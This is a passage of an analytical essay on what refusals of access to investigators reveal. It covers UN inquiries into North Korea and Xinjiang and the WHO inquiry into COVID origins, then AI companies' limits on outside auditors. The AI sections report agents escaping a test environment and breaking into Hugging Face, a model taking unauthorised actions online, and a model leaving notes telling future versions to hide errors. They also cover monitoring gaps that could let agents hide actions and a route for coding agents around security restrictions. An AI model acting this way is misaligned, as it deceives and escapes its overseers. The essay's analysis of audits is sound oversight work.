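| Official documents | Laws, statistics and facts the government admits | Officials leave out what embarrasses them |

Cross-checking helps because these biases differ. An exile who hates the government may exaggerate, but his bias doesn't affect whether a satellite image shows a watchtower. But cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Three reports that quote the same witness are one source, and a witness who has read about the camps may unknowingly describe what she read.

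UN investigators also state how strong evidence must be before they treat something as established. Just Security's *Accountability & North Korea in Light of the Commission of Inquiry's Report* notes that their standards vary. A common one is "reasonable grounds", which the UN commission on North Korea defined as a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person reason to believe something had happened.

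According to the UN Human Rights Council's text of the commission's findings, this standard of proof is lower than prosecutors would need to sustain an indictment, but high enough to call for further investigation. It is also much lower than the standard the International Court of Justice required Britain to meet in the Corfu Channel case. A finding can therefore meet the commission's standard while some real doubt remains, and news reports tend to leave out that doubt.

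### North Korea

In March 2013, the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry into human rights in North Korea. North Korea said it "totally and categorically" rejected the inquiry. According to the Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014), the commission tried to change the government's mind. It wrote to North Korea's mission in Geneva and to the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, asking for access. It also invited officials to attend its hearings and make submissions, and later sent them its full findings for correction. China turned down a separate request to visit its border region, where the commission wanted to interview North Koreans who had fled.

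The commission instead heard more than 80 witnesses and experts at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. The commission and its staff also held more than 240 confidential interviews. It put recordings and transcripts of the hearings online so that people could judge the witnesses for themselves. Kirby (2014), in *UN Commission of Inquiry on Human Rights Violations*, lists public hearings and a transparent method among the inquiry's lessons.

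The commission generally required one credible first-hand source, and corroboration from at least one other, to report an incident. It also judged a witness's honesty separately from the accuracy of the information, because honest people can be mistaken. Commercial satellite images confirmed that four political prison camps existed. The commission asked for sharper images from countries with better satellites but didn't get them.

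The commission acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. At most 30,000 North Koreans had left the country and could have testified, and most of them came from provinces near China. Many feared for their relatives and would not speak. People often took years to escape and then come forward, so the commission couldn't confirm many of the most recent allegations. Most of its witnesses also disliked the government. To offset this, the commission reviewed North Korea's reports to UN bodies and included the government's figures even where it couldn't confirm them. The reports gave some of the government's side, but they were a poor substitute for interviews with people who had stayed.

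The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) concluded that North Korea was committing systematic, widespread and gross human rights violations, many of them crimes against humanity. That December the UN Security Council discussed the findings, and only China and Russia voted against putting the subject on its agenda, according to CSIS's *Tenth Anniversary of UN Commission of Inquiry Report on Human Rights Abuses*.

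North Korea's state news agency said the witnesses had made up their testimony. The commission repeatedly asked for proof but received none, and it gave witnesses a chance to respond to the accusation.

Shin Dong-hyuk, a well-known witness, had described growing up in a prison camp and escaping from it. In January 2015, after North Korea had released a video in which his father disputed his account, Shin admitted that some of the events had happened at a different camp and at different times. North Korea said that this invalidated the commission's whole report. But the commission had heard hundreds of other people, so its main findings did not depend on him. If the report had relied mostly on Shin, his errors would have seriously weakened it, and North Korea's refusal to admit investigators would not have made up for that.

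### Xinjiang

The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, began asking for access to Xinjiang in 2018, after reports that China was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there. Three years later its head, Michelle Bachelet, said she could report no progress towards "meaningful access", according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. She visited in May 2022, and her office published its assessment on 31 August, the last day of her term.

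OHCHR (2022) interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, mostly remotely. Twenty-six of them said they had been detained or had worked in facilities there since 2016. The interviewees were a small group for a region of almost 26 million people, and all of them were willing and able to talk. More than a third had never told their stories publicly, so they were less likely to have shaped them for the press, though they could still have read other people's accounts.

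The office therefore relied heavily on documents, especially China's own laws, statistics and policy papers. It also used leaked police files and lists of detainees. It could take steps to authenticate only some of these, and it never based a finding on a leaked document alone. Satellite images showed that structures with high walls, watchtowers and barbed wire had appeared or expanded across Xinjiang since 2016. Chinese state media disputed some researchers' readings of such images and published photographs taken on the ground.

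China said the facilities were vocational training centres and people were free to leave. But none of the interviewees who had been inside said they could leave or even go home for a visit, and all of them described a heavy presence of armed guards. The UN human rights office concluded that China had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale from at least 2017 to 2019. It also found that allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment were credible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022).

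The office couldn't confirm how many people China had detained. A UN committee had cited estimates from tens of thousands to over a million. China said it couldn't give a number because people were "continuously coming and going".

China firmly opposed the release of the UN human rights office's assessment in a diplomatic note, which The Geneva Observer published as *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment*. China also wrote a long reply accusing the office of relying on lies and presuming China guilty, and the office attached this reply to the assessment at China's request.

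### The origins of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a different kind of question, because nobody had established that the pandemic began with any wrongdoing. In 2021 it appointed 27 independent experts to assess how the virus first infected people. The two main hypotheses were infection from an animal, perhaps one on sale in a Wuhan market, and an accident during research.

According to WHO (2025), China did not share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China instead proposed that investigators look into laboratories in other countries. ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026) reports that China still hadn't provided crucial details by March 2026. An international team had visited Wuhan in early 2021,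 but it did not physically inspect the laboratories' safety measures. Representatives of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies coronaviruses, verbally assured the team that they followed the proper procedures.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. WHO's experts met 52 times and worked mainly from published scientific papers, because they had no raw data from any source. Many early patients had visited the Huanan seafood market or lived near it, though doctors may have looked harder for cases there. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and DNA from animals that can catch it. Neither finding shows that an animal infected the first person, since an infected person could have brought the virus to the market. The experts said they could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident.

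The experts from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth expert resigned. Twenty-three of the original 27 restated the conclusion in *COVID's origins*, published in the journal *Nature* in 2026.

The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, calls this conclusion premature because the experts knew that much of the information about one hypothesis was missing. He has a point. Scientists could study swabs from the market but had no comparable records from the laboratories, so the lack of published evidence for an accident shows very little. Most scientific reviews favour an animal origin, but that adds little because the reviewers also lacked the laboratory records.

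But investigators can say which way the existing evidence points if they also say what is missing, as these experts did. The cluster of cases around the market is evidence for an animal origin whatever the laboratory records contain, though those records could outweigh it.

Some of the accusers withheld evidence too. The US government has officially adopted the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory, but by February 2026 it hadn't given WHO any intelligence to support this, according to Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*. China's secrecy can explain why the United States lacks proof from inside the laboratories, but not why it doesn't share the evidence it already has. The United States may have good reasons for withholding that evidence, such as protecting spies, but without seeing it, other people have little basis for relying on the US conclusion.

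### How much weight the refusals had

In the Xinjiang case, China's withholding of information was most revealing about how many people it had detained. The office wrote that, without plausible information to the contrary, it could reasonably conclude that the number was very significant. This inference was sound. China had published precise figures for its campaign in Xinjiang, including 12,995 arrested terrorists and 345,229 confiscated copies of religious materials, so it could presumably have counted the detainees it called trainees. Publishing a low number would have supported its position without revealing any obvious secret. China might have expected nobody to believe the number, but it could have let outsiders check it. The office also had interviews, documents and images that pointed to a large programme, so the missing number only added to evidence that was already strong.

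North Korea's refusal to admit the commission was weaker evidence, because it kept out nearly everyone. It had rejected the UN's special investigator for North Korea since the post began in 2004, and no other independent expert appointed by the UN's human rights body had visited since 1995.

North Korea's failure to answer the witnesses was slightly more telling. It could have sent a lawyer to London or a list of errors to Geneva without letting anyone into the country, and the video of Shin's father showed that it could challenge a witness when it wanted to. But it was boycotting the whole inquiry, so it might have ignored false testimony too. The commission said it could draw inferences "more comfortably" because North Korea had turned down so many chances to respond, but it sensibly did so only for information that already met its standard of proof.

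In the COVID case, China's refusal only limited what investigators could conclude. It withheld information about both the animals and the laboratories, so its secrecy is poor evidence of which was the source. China even held back data that supported an animal origin. Chinese scientists swabbed the market in early 2020, but the genetic data from the swabs, which revealed animal DNA, became available only in 2023. The WHO experts now consider the analysis of those data the most compelling evidence that the virus may have come from animals.

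In 2021 American intelligence agencies thought that China's lack of cooperation with investigations into the origins of COVID-19 partly reflected its own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead, as well as frustration that other countries were using the issue to put pressure on it. A government that doesn't know whether it is to blame has much the same reason to refuse an inspection as one that knows it is.

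### Staged visits

Bachelet's trip to China in 2022 set off a dispute about how much a guided visit can show. In Xinjiang she toured a prison and a former training centre. Chinese officials said she had seen the real Xinjiang, while US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said China's conditions had prevented a complete and independent assessment. Bachelet said the visit was not an investigation.

The tour was worth very little as an inspection. An official had announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, so a visit in 2022 couldn't show how guards had treated people in 2018. An earlier visit might not have helped either, because visitors would have heard good reports of the centres whether or not they were true. Former detainees told OHCHR that guards had ordered them to speak well of the centres to outsiders. Before a foreign delegation came, guards told one group to say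 everything was fine and that they could go home every night.

The trip still gave Bachelet a chance to press Chinese officials in person, and her office didn't treat the tour as evidence that the allegations were false. Other visitors have been less careful. In June 1944 Nazi Germany let the Red Cross delegate Maurice Rossel and two Danish officials tour Theresienstadt, a ghetto for Jews in occupied Czechoslovakia. The SS had planted gardens, set up fake shops and sent about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. Rossel wrote a favourable report, saying that the Nazis did not normally send prisoners on from Theresienstadt. That autumn they deported about 18,000 more people to Auschwitz, most of whom died.

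If Germany had refused the visit, the Red Cross would have kept its suspicions. Instead, the tour led its own delegate to give it false reassurance, and people had more reason to believe a Red Cross delegate than the SS. A staged visit can therefore mislead people more than a refusal, much as Farina and colleagues found with hand-picked evidence.

Investigators can make staging harder by choosing sites on the day, interviewing people in private and returning later to check that nobody has punished them. Private interviews are not enough if people expect punishment afterwards, so investigators may learn more from those who have already left the country. If the host rejects these conditions, investigators may do better to stay away. The host will probably accuse them of refusing to visit, so the investigators should publish their conditions before negotiations begin.

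## What an AI company's limits on auditors do and do not show

Outsiders can test an AI company's products without its permission, because anyone can pay to use them. They need permission to see almost everything else, including unreleased models, the inner workings of released ones, and what the company's employees and AI agents do with them. AI companies rarely refuse all such access. They usually admit auditors on conditions that determine which safety claims the auditors can check.

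### What each kind of access can test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, which may include its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can let the auditor retrain the model on their own examples. An auditor with white-box access can see and alter all of the model's internal calculations. A company can also give auditors access to its training data, logs and staff.

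| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses a given set of requests for help with a cyberattack | No secret phrase would make the model stop refusing |
| Grey-box | Retraining the model on a few harmful examples doesn't bring out a dangerous skill | Altering its internal calculations wouldn't bring out that skill either |
| White-box | Known ways of altering its internal calculations don't bring out the skill | Training never rewarded the model for hiding mistakes |
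| Training data | The company removed documents about making pathogens | The model can't work out how to make one |
| Logs | Last month's logs show no AI agent leaving its test environment | No agent left without the logs showing it |
| Staff | Employees follow the company's rules for approving a release | The approved model is safe |

Even the claims in the middle column are testable only up to a point, since a careful auditor can still miss something.

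A backdoor is a secret phrase that changes how a model behaves. An auditor who can only send messages would have to find the phrase by chance. Charnock and colleagues note that backdoors stay very hard to find this way even if the auditor also has all the training data, and that white-box access makes it easier. A company that withholds one kind of access therefore can't always make up for it by granting more of another.

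Auditors also need time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems. A company that gave auditors full access for only three days would therefore be allowing much less scrutiny than it seemed to.

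### When more access helps

The most detailed evidence on how much access audits need comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026). They trained small AI models to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model hardly helped, because the answer depends only on the model's outputs. The deepest access reduced the average error by at most 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals to an auditor checking for this kind of bias therefore withholds very little that would help.

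The second task was to catch a developer who cheats during the audit by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the numerical output behind the answer raised their score by an average of 0.08, and seeing all the model's internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. So auditors whom a company limits to final answers also have to trust that those answers are real.

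The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Auditors who saw 100 conversations and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than those who saw 3,000 conversations and no layers. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they scored 0.98, and more layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor who asks for one layer may therefore get most of the benefit with less risk to the company's secrets.

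But these lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. On other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and for one kind, more access made them worse. Full access would therefore not have been enough to show that a model doesn't lie. There were also only three tasks, and the first two used tiny models, so the results don't show how much access someone needs to judge whether a large model is plotting against its developers.

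### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and offered it only to approved partners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had not received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and similar American organisations got access.

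The timing looked bad for Anthropic because in August the institute had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, Anthropic replied that the model had deliberately been given internet access and tested without its usual restrictions.

British officials feared that the institute would lose access to the most advanced models. Some suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, though nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment on the institute's exclusion. It had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as fast as possible.

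The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a calmer account in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that when Anthropic released the model, it had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep these models from the British institute until American testing was done. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had replied to ITPro's questions when it published the story.

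If the official was right, the policy would also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. But around the same time, the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy let the British test a model once the Americans had finished, or officials applied it less consistently than the quotation suggests.

The institute has since tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. It published some of the results in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

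These events are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding a danger in Mythos 5.1. A preference for American testers, whether it came from the White House or from Anthropic, explains them best. A company might well keep out a tester that had just embarrassed it, but Anthropic also kept out every other foreign organisation, let in American ones that could have found the same flaws, and gave the institute the next version within about three months. Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the pattern well, because a British government laboratory is no more likely than an American company to pass them to a competitor.

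We can infer little from Anthropic's silence about its reasons, since a company following a government's request may not feel free to say so. Anthropic probably had no legal duty to submit the model, because De Zoete described the institute's access as based on "long-standing arrangements", which sounds more like custom than law.

British officials lost assurance because they had no test results of their own when Mythos 5.1 launched, and they couldn't determine exactly how it had behaved by testing Mythos 5.2 later. They could have tested Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model and was more widely available, but it has stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable refused to help with an attack, the testers would learn that the safeguards had worked, but not what the model could do without them.

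### OpenAI's promise and Apollo's complaint

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September, according to thezvi.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They were narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It gets six weeks with a few models and a selection of OpenAI's internal safety tests.

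Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest which employees it wants to talk to, but can discuss confidential matters only with those OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches the researchers, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported.

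In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outside experts told the news site TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems do what their developers intend. The safety group Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

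Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, Infobae reports. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

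Chen and Meinke may be describing the same access, since "our largest training run" and "one part of one model's training" can both be accurate. The disputed part is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and Chen confirmed that the run was OpenAI's largest of this kind.

Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Apollo agreed to assess four of them:

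- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their controls.
- Demanding tests don't provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, its reasoning would be detectable.

Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start on the first claim. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Records of one training run could show whether its rewards encouraged this, and an auditor who could also question the model could make some progress on the second and fourth claims. But even a perfect record of training wouldn't show what models did later, when employees used them, so Apollo would need other logs to test the third claim. It would also need to examine more than one model to draw conclusions about OpenAI's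 models in general.

In its November announcement, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage. If Meinke is right, the company has retreated from both Altman's pledge and the agreement it announced three weeks earlier. But if Chen is right, Meinke has mistaken an opening offer for the final scope.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore know that the access is narrower than Altman promised, but not whether OpenAI has refused Apollo anything since the two agreed on the work. Apollo could make the dispute much clearer by asking for particular records, such as a month of logs from internal use. The complaint would be much weaker if OpenAI provided them, and if it refused, others could at least examine its reason.

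### Why a broken promise says more

A company that announces in advance that auditors can't read its internal messages reveals very little, because companies with nothing dangerous to hide also have private messages. A company can reveal more by promising access and then withdrawing it.

Suppose that 100 AI companies are hiding a serious flaw and another 100 have none. In each group, 60 companies say from the start that auditors can't see internal messages, because the messages contain trade secrets. This rule doesn't help anyone tell the groups apart. The other 40 in each group promise full access. Just before the auditors arrive, four of the companies without a flaw withdraw their promise because they had overlooked some drawback, and 20 of those hiding a flaw withdraw theirs because they have realised what the auditors would find. Breaking the promise is therefore five times as common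 among the companies hiding a flaw.

Few innocent companies break a promise of access, because those with the most valuable secrets never make one. A company knows it has trade secrets before it promises access, so it can't credibly cite them later as a reason to refuse. It needs to point to something that has changed since the promise or that it could easily have missed at the time.

This reasoning works only if companies think before they promise. It would have failed for the psychologists who broke their signed promise to share data, because signing was routine and breaking the promise had few consequences for them.

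Altman's pledge may have been almost as casual. He made it in a social media post during a scandal, in response to a competitor's pledge. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called it "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but he was well placed to know, because he had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. His explanation is that the company promised carelessly, not that it was hiding a danger.

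OpenAI may still keep the promise. It calls the November agreements a first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. If the assessors can again see much less than an employee can, the first-phase explanation will become hard to believe.

OpenAI has arguably kept its promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives and President Trump signed in late September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to the accord. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work, so almost any evaluation would satisfy it. Altman's promise, however, was specific enough for others to notice that OpenAI hadn't kept it. Outsiders should now rely less on OpenAI's informal promises about access, whatever they think of its models.

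### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

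Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

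Both companies have real secrets to protect, and auditors often need that same information. For example, the details of how a company rewards its models would help a rival train a better model, but they are also some of the best evidence of whether training encourages deception. Honest people can disagree about whether to cut a passage that contains them.

A company can protect its secrets by removing them from a report, without having the power to approve the report's conclusions. Anthropic wants that power over new evaluators' reports apparently because they may misunderstand what they see, but a right to comment already deals with that. Approval power would also let it block an accurate report. Even if Anthropic never used that power, a favourable report by a new evaluator would be less reassuring, because readers couldn't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

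One of OpenAI's recent audits didn't match the company's description of its standard practice. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators expected more openness in later evaluations, and the November agreements let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affect their conclusions. But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most advanced ones.

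Evaluators can also censor themselves. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

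That was candid of them, and it gives readers a reason to treat the gently worded parts of such reports with some caution, because an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a motive to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be.

### Secrets, security, staff time and governments

AI companies give four main reasons for limiting auditors, and each explains some limits better than others.

Trade secrets are a serious concern because the same few organisations evaluate several competing companies. An evaluator who has learned why one company's method works can hardly forget it while advising another, and so could do damage without stealing anything. Access to a model's outputs can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gave to words.

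Companies can reduce these risks without shutting auditors out. OpenAI made METR and Redwood use OpenAI devices that never left the building. Companies have also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If a company has all these protections and still refuses to show something, it should be able to explain what they fail to protect. OpenAI, for example, shouldn't have to hand over every internal Slack conversation about salaries and product launches, but it could let an auditor search for messages about a named safety incident while an employee watches.

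Security is a better reason for withholding some things than others. Evaluators often want a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a thief or a dishonest evaluator could use it to attack someone. Detailed knowledge of the safeguards would also help people get around them. But an auditor who reads old logs on a company's computer can't steal the model, so security is a weak reason for withholding the logs unless they contain something dangerous.

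Supervising auditors takes staff time, and few employees know how to do it. This can explain why OpenAI began with small teams and short visits, but not why employees need authorisation to talk to Apollo, since keeping a list of approved employees adds work. That rule looks more like an attempt to prevent leaks or control what auditors hear. It matters more because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make even approved employees careful about what they say.

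If a company says it excluded auditors because of a government order or request, outsiders can check that claim by watching whether access resumes once the government is satisfied. The British test of Mythos 5.2 counts in Anthropic's favour, though it doesn't prove that a request caused the earlier exclusion.

Companies may also limit auditors to protect themselves in court, a reason they are less keen to give. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has an obvious motive to keep incident records from anyone who might publish them, whether the records would show that it was reckless or only give lawyers something to quote.

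The table gives the explanation that best fits each restriction and the claim that it leaves untested.

| Restriction | Likeliest explanation | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release | A preference for American testers | What the model could do, as far as Britain could check for itself |
| OpenAI's evaluators can't read Slack | Commercial caution | Whether employees discuss problems that official documents omit |
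| Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees | Commercial caution and a wish to control the message | Whether other employees know of problems |
| Apollo sees only one part of one model's training, if Meinke is right | Unclear | Whether models have undermined controls during internal use |
| Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Commercial caution | Whether those models are safe, as far as the public can tell |
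| METR gets a narrower assessment than it proposed | Cost, legal risk or embarrassment | How common incidents like the Hugging Face attack are |

None of these restrictions is strong evidence of a hidden danger, since cautious companies with safe models would probably impose most of them too. METR's narrower scope deserves the most suspicion. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, and OpenAI chose to begin with a single training run. A company with a bad safety record would want to keep auditors away from its incident records most of all. But a company with an average record and a large lawsuit would want to keep them away too, so the restriction doesn't settle whether OpenAI is hiding a danger.

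thezvi points out a gap that no single restriction explains. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A favourable result from all four would therefore leave that claim where it was.

### Open companies look worse

When METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

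News outlets were right to report the flaws. But a company that had let nobody examine its monitoring would have avoided such headlines, even if its system was much worse. Anthropic was in a similar position in August, when the British institute described what Mythos 5 had done on the internet. The institute could report this only because Anthropic had given it the model.

Ranking AI companies by their published flaws tends to put the most open ones at the bottom. It is fairer to compare how many flaws auditors found relative to how hard they looked, and to treat a company that nobody has examined as unknown. Inspectors nearly always find something on a first inspection, as American inspectors did at Chinese audit firms.

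OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the evaluators in, since a company that knew its monitoring was hopeless would have been less likely to do so. That credit doesn't extend to the parts it kept closed. If the public notices only the flaws and gives no credit for the access, other companies will learn that it is safer to keep auditors out.

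## How AI policy can respond when auditors are refused access

When an AI company refuses auditors access, policymakers usually have to decide how to respond without knowing why it refused. The possible responses differ in how much they depend on assumptions about the company's reasons, and in how much they would hurt a company with nothing to hide.

| Response | What it assumes about the refusal | Cost to an innocent company | Status in early December 2026 |
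|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the limits | Nothing | Some embarrassment, and perhaps a hint about its secrets | In some evaluators' contracts |
| Cap the claim | Only that outsiders couldn't check | It can't advertise safety that it may really have | A proposal |
| Score silence as failure | A company with good news would have shared it | A bad grade that it may not deserve | Used in at least one public ranking |
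| Compel access | The public's need to know outweighs the company's reasons | Legal costs, less secrecy, and fines if it still refuses | Law in the EU, a bill in the US Congress |
| Remove the excuse | The company's stated reason may be genuine | Staff time, and some remaining risk of leaks | Arranged case by case |

### Publishing the limits

The easiest response is to let auditors tell readers what they couldn't see or say. METR (2026) did a basic version of this in June by opening its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers could then treat the post with some caution, although they couldn't learn from the note what OpenAI had changed, if anything.

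Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't confirm it from the logs, Apollo can't report the outage. It can report that OpenAI declined to make an attestation, and that Apollo's conclusions about monitoring are weaker as a result. Readers shouldn't infer much about the monitoring system from the refusal, since OpenAI might have declined because the engineer was wrong, but they would know not to rely on a clean result.

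According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If OpenAI rejected a question during negotiations, that question might never appear in the report as unanswered.

Auditors can publish what they want before they negotiate, so that anyone can compare it with the final agreement. METR published a proposal for assessing AI companies in October. When OpenAI announced its agreement with METR the following month, it acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reported.

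Publishing a list of refused requests does little harm to an innocent company, because the auditor isn't accusing it of anything. A very detailed list could reveal a secret project, but the auditor can avoid that by describing what was withheld in general terms, such as "records of one unreleased model".

### Capping the claim

A list of an audit's limits helps only people who read it, and a company can still announce that independent experts have audited it while leaving the limits deep in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler signal, a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" that would show how much confidence an audit can support.

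At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of the most capable AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

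Regulators, insurers and customers could use these levels to cap what a company may claim. Suppose outside auditors test a company's released model and find no dangerous skills, but the company won't show them its logs of internal use. The company could report that test result, but it couldn't claim that outsiders had confirmed that its AI agents stay under control inside the company. Similarly, financial auditors can already qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client keeps them from important records.

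This approach is fairer to innocent companies than most alternatives, because nobody has to guess why a company closed its logs. A company with a good reason to close them loses only a selling point.

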